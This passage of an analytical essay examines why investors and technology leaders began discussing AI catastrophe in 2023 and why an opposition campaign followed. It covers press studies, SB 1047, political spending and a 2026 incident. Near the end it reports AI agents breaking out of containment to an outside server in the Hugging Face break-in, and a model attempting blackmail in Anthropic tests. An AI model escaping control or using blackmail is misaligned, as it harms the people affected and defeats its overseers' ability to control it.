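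A rise of that size could have exposed investors who followed the news in spring 2023 to many more warnings, even if no newspaper had become more alarmed. If 5% of articles about AI mention catastrophe, for example, an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 articles raises the number that mention it from 50 to 500. The period that Ryazanov and colleagues studied ends at about the time of the statement on extinction, so their figures cannot be used to date the backlash.

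A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* from October 2024 looked at tone. Its authors were Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Abraham Bernstein, Steffen Staab and Anita Gohdes. According to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), published by the Berlin university where Gohdes teaches, the five found a surge of AI news in 2023, driven largely by generative AI. They classed 46% of the articles on generative AI as negative, and found that positive coverage had declined. They also described four narratives:

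- existential risk, in which future systems escape human control
- effective accelerationism, in which the benefits of fast development far outweigh small risks
- immediate societal risks, such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access
- balanced risks, in which governments deal with both present and existential dangers.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes the study as measuring the volume and sentiment of AI news and then proposing the narratives. The study did not count how many articles told each story, so the 46% combines stories about extinction with stories about faked photographs, and does not show how much of the gloom was about catastrophe.

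The tone researchers find also depends on what they collect. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) found that mainstream media covered generative AI mostly positively and emphasised growth and innovation. Negative passages concerned ethics and security, and the centre found alarmist material mainly in unverified sources. Both results can be true, since 46% is less than half, and software that scores an article's mood may class a report on a chipmaker's record profits as positive and a report on deepfakes as negative. The results give little support to the idea that the press as a whole began promoting fears of extinction.

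The fear was not new to journalists either. Anthis and colleagues mention an earlier study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for its use in health care.

### From product stories to warnings

According to Columbia Journalism Review, television stations began to run almost daily stories about the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft in early 2023, and the business channel CNBC aired the most. Subramaniam Vincent, who runs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told the magazine that coverage of the technology "tends to be led by what the companies say" it will do.

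Vincent meant this as a criticism of hype, but it also helps to explain the warnings that followed. Reporters who relied on chief executives for news of what AI would do kept doing so when the executives said it might end humanity. *Fortune* covered the pause letter in March 2023 by listing the founders who had signed, and reported on Altman's signature under the extinction statement in May. CNN's headline from the Yale meeting in June was also about chief executives. Business reporters could cover extinction using the same sources they used for products, which made the change quick, and easy to reverse once the same companies went back to talking about their products.

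Newsletters followed a different course, because most have one author with settled opinions. Ben Thompson, who largely agreed with Andreessen, interviewed him at length in *Stratechery* in June 2023. Andrew Ng, who writes a regular letter in *The Batch*, the newsletter of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, had dismissed fears of evil machines since 2015. By the time he wrote against the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, his focus had shifted from how distant the danger was to how regulation would affect developers, but he had not changed sides.

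### Two rival camps

After the crisis at OpenAI, many outlets presented AI risk as a contest. In December 2023, The Free Press described effective altruists against accelerationists. Two months later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column "AI's doom or boom" presented the same contest to a general business audience. On one side were people who had built AI and feared it. The column cited Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, Altman and Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. On the other side was Andreessen, whom the column described as equally certain that a "techno-utopia" was coming.

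"Equal certainty" was a poor description, because neither Amodei nor Altman was certain of doom. Amodei's estimate implies at least a 75% chance that AI does not destroy humanity, and he added that in that case things would go "really, really great." Altman thought that AI would probably be good. Both were selling the technology. The column also tied people who feared AI to a convicted fraudster by calling effective altruism Bankman-Fried's, although others had founded the movement and he was a donor.

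The Axios column's most revealing mistake was to list the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li between Amodei and Hinton because she had spoken of "catastrophic risks to society." Her examples were misinformation, disruption to jobs, bias and invasions of privacy. That summer she was one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, but a reader relying on the column would have expected her to support the bill.

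The column pointed out that both camps believed AI was immensely powerful, and that this belief was flattering to people who made or financed it. It also quoted Srinivas Narayanan, an OpenAI vice president, who said of the fear of doom, "I just don't know." That answer may have been common among engineers and investors, but it was unlikely to make headlines.

### The verdict of January 2025

At the start of 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch concluded that Silicon Valley had "stifled" the AI doom movement the previous year. A few days earlier, in Techdirt's *2024* (2024), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt had described the same decline. Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, thought the panic had peaked and then fallen mainly because the people spreading it had made demands extreme enough to backfire. This account suggests that the movement discredited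 itself, whereas TechCrunch's word suggests that the industry silenced it. Weiss-Blatt also thought the panic kept growing into 2024 before it fell, while Benaich dated the cooling mainly to the months after the crisis at OpenAI.

Weiss-Blatt's best evidence concerns particular proposals. According to the article, the Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Meta's Llama 2 exceeded that limit, and users had downloaded it almost 32 million times by September 2023 without any known catastrophe. This is fair grounds for criticizing whoever chose the limit, and it gave investors a concrete example of a warning that came too early, but it does not show that a more capable model would be safe to publish.

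The rest of the article is weaker. Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruists had given $1.6 billion to groups worried about existential risk. Of this, about $780 million came from Open Philanthropy and about $665 million from the Future of Life Institute's sale of a cryptocurrency donation. The institute can spend its share over many years, so the total doesn't measure what the movement spent on campaigning in 2024. Weiss-Blatt also compared the movement to a doomsday cult, as Andreessen had. The article has no count of news stories to support its claim that the panic had fallen, and one reader commented, "If anything, it's higher than it was."

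"Stifled" was too strong a word even at the time. Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins in 2024, and it failed because the governor vetoed it. Campaigners also stayed active afterwards. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety since launching a digital media programme the year before, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some of the videos were about how fast AI was improving rather than extinction, and some of the creators did not share the movement's worst fears. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Donald Trump were still spending money to attack "doomers," which suggests that Silicon Valley had not silenced them.

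### What the contest left out

The split between doomers and accelerationists covers only two of the four narratives in the 2024 study. It omits the people who worried most about present harms. Benaich noted in 2023 that their field, AI ethics, still produced far more papers than existential or extreme risk did, but asked whether existential risk had "stolen the spotlight." The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google, called existential risk a distraction from worker exploitation, copyright violation and the concentration of power.

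That complaint rests on the assumption that people can worry about only one thing at a time. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found otherwise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. If they are right, editors didn't need to choose between the subjects for their readers' sake, and researchers on present harms had less to fear from publicity about extinction than they thought.

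People who doubted that AI was powerful enough to justify either hope or terror were also missing. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said in 2023 that no existing model or technique could pose a risk of extinction, however far it was extended. Yann LeCun of Meta thought it premature to discuss the safety of human-level AI before anyone had a design for "dog-level AI." The press often presented LeCun as an opponent of the doomers, but the argument that AI is still primitive also counts against Andreessen's promise that it will soon save the world.

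Anthis and colleagues analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main debates, over whether to slow AI down or speed it up, whether developers should design AI from the top down or let abilities emerge from huge amounts of computation, and whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind. A person can see AI as only a tool and still want to slow it down, because a tool can help someone make a biological weapon. The press often used the image of a rebellious machine to represent all catastrophic risk, which made that position easy to overlook.

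Benaich also made the politics look neater than they were. On a 2024 slide headed "Safety goes partisan (sort of)," he set the Republican promise to repeal Biden's executive order beside a roadmap for AI policy that both parties in Congress had supported that May. Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the presidential election, fitted neither camp. Observers had widely understood her remarks at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 as a criticism of its focus on safety at the expense of ethics.

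## Which explanations of the two shifts survive testing

Investors and founders began to discuss AI catastrophe openly in the six months between ChatGPT's release and the statement on extinction. Andreessen published his case against the idea a week after that statement. Because the two shifts came so close together, an explanation that applies to all of 2023, such as the surge of investment in AI, fits both equally well and so can't explain either one. A good explanation has to roughly match the months when the shifts happened, and it should also account for who spoke and who kept quiet.

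Few people made both shifts. Altman, Musk, Tallinn and Hogarth had worried about AI for years before 2023. Verdon had mocked AI safety since early in the pandemic, and Andreessen was talking with him on Twitter before the pause letter appeared. So the main question is less why people changed their minds than why the worried people found an audience in the spring of 2023 and their opponents began a campaign that summer.

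### Why catastrophe became a respectable subject

ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the public its first direct experience of a capable language model. If that experience made people worry, talk of catastrophe should have started soon after November 2022 and spread to people with little earlier interest in it, and it did both. AutoGPT set off the *All-In* debate on regulation about two weeks after its release. Eric Schmidt, who had played down the danger in 2016, told a *Wall Street Journal* event in May 2023 that AI was an existential risk. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, he defined this as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed."

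Capability alone does not explain the change, though. GPT-3 was also a large jump, and the investors who noticed it in 2020 talked about startups. Models kept improving in 2024 while talk of extinction cooled. The winter of 2022 was different because anybody could try the software, including an investor's limited partners and children, and because famous scientists then said it frightened them. An investor who raised extinction in 2020 risked looking like a crank, but by May 2023 could cite Geoffrey Hinton's warnings.

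Even so, most venture partners stayed quiet, and almost none signed the statement on extinction. This weakens the idea that only fear for their reputations had kept them from speaking. The two-deal example suggests another reason, that a small chance of catastrophe rarely changes which company a fund should back, and ChatGPT did not change that.

A more cynical explanation, that talk of doom sells AI, fits poorly with what technology leaders have said. According to Belsunces Gonçalves's theory of "deep hype", venture capital depends on promises so grand and distant that nobody can check them, including the promise to protect humanity from AI. If so, the people who gained most from the boom should have warned most. The Obsolete Newsletter surveyed the heads of the largest technology companies in December 2024 and found nearly the opposite. Musk was the only current leader among them who had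 explicitly said that AI posed an existential risk. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* that AI was "no different than how microwaves work." Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and in 2023 he still expected AI to do more good than harm.

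A narrower version of the theory survives this. Nvidia and Microsoft did not need frightening stories to raise money, but OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies with enormous bills. A commenter on the newsletter thought Altman had stressed extinction to win support for OpenAI and dropped it once it became inconvenient. Altman's tone did change. Just before the board dismissed him in November 2023, he said that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct," and his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. But he gave his starkest warning in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, and he softened his language while the company was still raising billions. The newsletter's author, who had spoken to many people in the industry, guessed that Altman believed the 2015 warning when he wrote it. Sincere belief fits the dates better than a sales campaign does,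 though a mixture of the two is possible.

The remaining explanations account poorly for the shift toward engagement. FTX failed in November 2022, so dislike of effective altruism should have made catastrophic AI risk a less welcome subject just as it was becoming respectable. When Altman made the "lights-out" remark in January 2023, regulation was still remote and neither American party had adopted AI risk as an issue.

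### Why the opposition began when it did

If the threat of rules drove the opposition, campaigns should start when a rule becomes likely, grow before votes, and ease when the threat passes. The dates match this pattern well. Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing on 16 May 2023, and Sacks accused him of regulatory capture three days later. Andreessen published on 6 June, citing the influence of hysterical people on lawmakers as one reason. His firm organised a letter within days of Biden's order in October.

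SB 1047 provides the clearest test because its text and its chances of passing changed at different times. Few investors said anything in the eight months after Wiener published his outline. Andreessen Horowitz released its podcast about the bill sixteen days after the state Senate passed it, and Y Combinator's letter followed. Any harm the bill posed to startups was as great in March as in June, but the investors reacted when it looked likely to pass.

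The pattern held after 2024. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The next month, Andreessen Horowitz's founders and others launched a political group, Leading the Future, to campaign for national AI rules that would override state laws.

The threat of regulation does not explain where the opinions came from. Verdon and bayeslord wrote their manifesto in 2022, when there was no bill to stop, and Andrew Ng had been dismissing fears of evil machines since 2015. Legislation turned such views into a campaign with lawyers and money. Nor does the threat explain why investors facing the same bills took different sides. General Catalyst saw the same prospect of regulation as Andreessen Horowitz but responded with voluntary commitments, and Hogarth went to work for a government.

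### What the money predicts

Investment is the explanation that outsiders reach for first. Stanford University's annual *AI Index* gives these approximate totals for private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text, pictures and code:

| Year | Private investment in generative AI | Prominent commentary on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3 billion | Mostly silence |
| 2023 | $25 billion | Discussion, then opposition |
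| 2024 | $34 billion | The campaign against SB 1047 |

The eightfold rise in 2023 happened in the same year as both shifts, and an annual total cannot explain why the mood differed between April and June. Private investment in AI of every kind fell in 2022 and again in 2023, so on that broader measure investors were putting in less money when they were most vocal. The narrower measure, which rose eightfold, is more relevant because the argument was about general models.

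Financial interests are also a poor predictor of who took which side. Tallinn and Moskovitz owned parts of Anthropic and kept warning about the risks. Hogarth agreed to give up his AI investments in the summer of 2023, in the middle of generative AI's best year yet, to work on its dangers. He probably would not have done so if his holdings had decided his opinions.

Andreessen Horowitz had bought OpenAI shares while Altman was calling for licences. In September 2024, Reuters reported that the firm was among the investors putting $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever had signed the statement on extinction, and his new company's sole purpose was to build a superintelligence that people could control. Sequoia Capital also invested, as did SV Angel, whose founder, Ron Conway, was lobbying against SB 1047. The deal became public a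 week after the California legislature passed the bill, while investors were still pressing Newsom to veto it.

So these firms objected to a law, not to people who feared superintelligence or to safety as a company's aim. This is consistent with a commercial motive or with an honest belief that researchers would handle the problem better than legislators. It is harder to reconcile with Andreessen's description of the fear as an apocalypse cult, unless the firm thought Sutskever would make money anyway, as a fund could by the reasoning of the two-deal example.

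### Effective altruism, party politics and China

If anger over FTX had driven the opposition, it should have begun in November 2022 and come mainly from firms that lost money on FTX. Sequoia wrote off its entire FTX investment of more than $200 million, and Andreessen Horowitz had not invested. Yet Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign, and Sequoia played a much smaller part. The crisis at OpenAI also came too late to have started the opposition, since Andreessen had already published the June essay and the manifesto.

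The two scandals made opposition easier to join. An investor who had never thought about whether machines can have goals could dismiss the whole subject as a concern of Bankman-Fried's friends. Neither Khosla's attack on the OpenAI directors' "religion" nor Garry Tan's jibe at SB 1047's supporters required an opinion on AI risk. Dislike of effective altruism probably widened the opposition considerably in 2024, though nobody has measured by how much.

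Party politics also came too late to be the explanation. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, thirteen months after the essay. Party loyalty did not predict who opposed SB 1047 in California that summer either. Musk endorsed Trump three days before Andreessen and Horowitz did, then supported the bill. It was a Democratic state senator's bill, but Nancy Pelosi and Reid Hoffman, one of the Democrats' largest donors, opposed it, and the Democratic governor vetoed it. Khosla had raised money for Joe Biden and still thought the danger of sentient AI was not worth discussing.

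Khosla breaks the pattern in a second way. In March 2024 he argued publicly with Andreessen over open models, asking whether Andreessen would have made the Manhattan Project open source. Khosla wanted to keep the most capable models from China, and as an investor in OpenAI he also had a stake in a company that kept its models closed. Both men dismissed the idea that AI would turn on its makers, but they took opposite positions on publishing models, which suggests that "opposition" covered several different policies.

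Andreessen ranked rivalry with China as the greatest danger in 2023, and it has been a constant theme since. But it predates both shifts and is equally compatible with fear of AI. Schmidt regards AI as an existential risk, by which he mostly means misuse, and he wants the United States to race. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, he told a Harvard audience in November 2024 that even a few months' lead could give a profound advantage and that America was falling behind. Six months earlier he had told Bloomberg that America was two or three years ahead. He worried about China under both assessments, so the facts about who was ahead probably did not drive his worry. Talk of China gave opponents of regulation an argument that worked in Washington, but it does not explain why their opposition began when it did.

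### Air Street's account of the cooling

In *Vibe shifts*, published in December 2024, Nathan Benaich's Air Street Press gave the fullest investor's explanation of why the mood had changed. It argued that safety advocates had won much of what they asked for, including a capable government institute in Britain and testing of the labs' best models before release, and that frightening predictions had not come true. It also argued that companies needed revenue and had seen in SB 1047 what legislation based on fear of extinction looked like, and that Trump's return made it unwise to appear opposed to American technology. Air Street rejected the idea that safety talk had been a marketing trick or a scheme for regulatory capture. Its example of the change was Amodei, who warned Congress about biological weapons in 2023 and then published a long, hopeful essay on AI in 2024.

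The safety movement's success gave its members a reason to relax, but it doesn't explain why its opponents fought harder in 2024. The explanation does fit people like the heads of the labs, who could now tell a worried journalist that the government was testing their models.

The explanation that predicted harms did not arrive is stronger, and it fits some real cases. Investors saw the panic over AutoGPT in 2023, then saw that most agents could barely complete a task. Air Street also argued that many alarming results in safety research depended on convoluted attacks that nobody would encounter in practice. Readers who had expected deepfakes to cause chaos in the 2024 elections had some reason to trust the next warning less when that didn't happen.

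The failure of predicted harms to arrive cannot explain the start of the opposition, because in June 2023 GPT-4 was only twelve weeks old and too little time had passed. Most of the serious warnings had not reached their dates by December 2024 either. Amodei had told the Senate in July 2023 that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks in two to three years, which meant 2025 or 2026. The statement on extinction gave no date. Air Street also appealed to Amara's Law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. If the law applies to AI's dangers, it undercuts the conclusion, because it implies that they will arrive later than forecast and be worse in the long term than people expect.

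Air Street's case against the regulatory capture theory rests on SB 1047. If safety talk had been a plan to crush competitors, the large companies should have welcomed a law that would have hurt open-source rivals, but they opposed it or lobbied to weaken it. This is a good argument against the simple version of the theory. It is weaker against the version in which a company wanted federal rules it could help write and disliked a state law written without its help. It also isn't evidence against the marketing theory, since a firm can advertise its product as dangerously powerful and still oppose every bill.

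Later events make the argument look even weaker. By August 2026 Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk were all supporting a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of an *All-In* episode. If opposing a law in 2024 showed that the labs were not scheming, supporting a regulator in 2026 should show that they were. A better conclusion is that support for regulation is a poor test of motive, because a frightened executive and a calculating one would both ask for it. The details of the regulation they ask for would distinguish the two, especially whether it exempts small companies.

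Air Street was also inconsistent about outside pressure. It thought fundraising, customers and a new president had persuaded the labs to stop talking about extinction, but it did not count such pressures among the reasons they had started. Commercial interest can encourage such talk as well as discourage it. Most likely, the lab heads were sincerely worried, and how much they said about it changed with the consequences of speaking.

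### The test of 2026

The incidents of 2026 allow a fairer test of the opponents than anything from 2020 to 2024. Andreessen had complained that people who feared AI could point to no evidence. If weak evidence was the real obstacle, the break-in at Hugging Face and later cases should have changed the minds of at least some of the leading opponents. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered the break-in the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about, although the immediate damage was limited.

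Sceptics did not have to abandon their position. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which had found earlier that year that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. In October, the journalist Eoin Higgins argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that they had followed a logical route to an outside server. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he blamed the panic on reporters who repeated the industry's stories about its own power. But an agent that takes a logical route its owners never intended is close to what safety researchers had predicted, so his description is less reassuring than he meant it to be. It was reasonable to expect sceptics to soften their views somewhat.

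Andreessen Horowitz treated the break-in as a problem for security software. Five weeks after the news, it promoted a conversation between one of its partners and the heads of two security companies about how security tools are designed to stop people or malware, and AI agents are neither. One part was titled "Models escaping containment." The firm had published the comparison with a toaster in 2023, and now it was calmly discussing how to sell protection against software that gets out. That is sensible for a venture firm, and it is some progress, but the firm did not go on to support the rules it had opposed.

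Others saw the same event as an argument for open models. Hugging Face had needed AI to defend itself but had to use Chinese open models, because the Trump administration had required the makers of the best American models to restrict what they would do in cybersecurity. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, and a coalition it led published a letter defending open-weight models. Musk replied "Jensen is right," and Mark Zuckerberg praised open source. In the same issue, Ella Markianos objected that a company can cut off an attacker who uses its closed model, but nobody can withdraw an open one. Both points are correct, since the restrictions left Hugging Face worse defended, and a freely available model as capable as OpenAI's might have helped far more attackers than victims.

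Platformer's author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, used the issue's main column to answer people who blamed the agents' behaviour on science fiction in their training data. Andreessen had said something similar that spring, after Anthropic traced a model's attempts at blackmail in tests to stories about dangerous AI. Verdon called this idea hyperstition. The columnist replied that if such stories are self-fulfilling, people should worry more.

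*All-In* held a real debate in April 2023, but its episode of 21 August 2026 was much more one-sided, according to Shortform's summary. Sacks said that the proposed regulator would amount to an approval agency for AI, protect the largest firms and push new models into a queue. He also accused Anthropic of engineering alarming studies. The summary contains errors, such as dating Amodei's 2025 forecast about jobs to 2023, so its other details may be unreliable. But as it reports him, Sacks's argument did not depend on how dangerous the agents were. He repeated the accusation of regulatory capture that he had made against Altman in May 2023.

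Chamath Palihapitiya is the more interesting case because he had once disagreed, wanting an FDA for AI in April 2023. In August 2026 he argued that outsiders can check open models but must trust a closed company's claims, and the panel blamed the FDA for driving biotechnology abroad. It is unclear from the summary whether he still wanted an agency. If he had given up the idea, he moved towards the opposition while the evidence of danger grew.

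David Friedberg changed in another way. In 2023 he doubted that anyone could enforce a rule on software that fits on a hard drive. By 2026 he was describing AI that improves itself without human help, which he thought would make ordinary oversight obsolete. That is a central premise of people who fear losing control of AI. He concluded that heavy regulation would drive the labs abroad and that America should keep them at home, where it could at least watch them.

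In October, investors and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week welcomed Washington's light regulation of AI. Trump had just hosted technology executives for the signing of a 308-word voluntary safety agreement. According to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), speakers at an investment meeting in a series organised by Andreessen Horowitz praised the government's support for the industry and talked about the money to be made from defence. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the reporter that the agreement was "no substitute for hard law."

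### Who did change position

The people who changed their positions were mostly at the labs. In September 2026 Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development, and Altman and Musk endorsed the call within days (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani 2026) reports that OpenAI also pressed for mandatory national safety requirements and expressed support for state laws. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

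Some critics thought the two companies were trying to win over investors before going public and voters before the midterm elections. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but asking to go slower is an unusual way to attract shareholders. Musk's position was also in tension with his support for open-weight models in July, since nobody can slow down a model that others have already copied.

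A few commentators also changed their views. Jason Calacanis, the *All-In* host most worried about speed in 2023, wrote in February 2026 that he had never seen technologists voice concern so strongly. He posted this before the Hugging Face break-in, so that event cannot have influenced him. PJ Media (2026), a conservative site, quoted the post in an article urging readers to take the threat seriously. The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote soon after ChatGPT's release that language models would not destroy humanity. About three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that things had become scarier and admitted that a sick rabbit had also influenced his gloomiest post.

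The incidents could have changed the minds of the most prominent opponents in venture capital, but their positions moved very little. This suggests that the rules, rather than missing evidence, were the main thing holding them back. It does not prove that they are insincere. They may regard the incidents as ordinary software failures, and Andreessen may still be waiting for something more devious.

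### Political spending in 2025 and 2026

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group that Andreessen Horowitz supported in 2024. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and drew much of its support from Anthropic. AI groups of all kinds spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

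The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was still about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Opponents of regulation thus put their largest effort into stopping a legislator who had co-written a safety law, as the threat-of-rules explanation would predict.

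The networks then retreated. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum on a competitive seat, supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline." The groups could still advertise a high success rate because they had mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows the same pattern at Fairshake, which won all 74 races where its candidate was a favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

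Brockman gave $25 million but declined to give a promised second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes a June message in which he told OpenAI's staff he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group he had funded had become. Employees had criticised the gift as an attempt to block regulation, and in July some of them pledged more than $200,000 to a rival group. Brockman sent the message before the Hugging Face break-in, so pressure from colleagues explains his decision better than new evidence of danger does. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

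Andreessen Horowitz did not pull back in the same way. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, put spending by the firm and its founders on the 2026 elections at $115 million, well above their gifts to Leading the Future. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, started his own AI super PAC and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. It also cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, which found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships. If that is right, Sacks was blaming the wrong people, and defeating the "doomers" would not make AI much more popular.

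The explanations compare as follows.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump in visible capability | Talk of catastrophe starts soon after ChatGPT and grows with the models | It started on time, but GPT-3 had prompted little and talk cooled in 2024 as models improved | Helped to start engagement, along with warnings from famous scientists |
| Money invested in AI | People with large AI holdings take the same side | Tallinn, Moskovitz and Andreessen all held AI shares and disagreed | Raised the stakes without deciding the sides |
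| Talk of doom as marketing | Those who gain most from AI warn most | Huang, Nadella and Bezos played the danger down | Weak in general, possible for a single lab |
| The threat of rules | Campaigns start when a rule looks likely to pass | SB 1047 drew little notice until it cleared the state Senate | Best explanation of when opposition started and grew |
| Dislike of effective altruism | Opposition follows FTX, led by firms that lost money | Engagement followed FTX, and Andreessen Horowitz had not invested in it | Widened the opposition later |
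| Party politics | Republicans oppose safety rules and Democrats support them | Musk supported SB 1047, and Hoffman and Pelosi opposed it | Too late to start the opposition, stronger after 2024 |
| Rivalry with China | People who fear China dismiss AI risk | Schmidt feared both | An argument for speed more than a cause |
| Harms that did not arrive | Opposition grows as forecasts fail, and softens if harm appears | Andreessen wrote before any forecast could fail, and the incidents of 2026 moved few opponents | Helped to cool the talk in 2024 |
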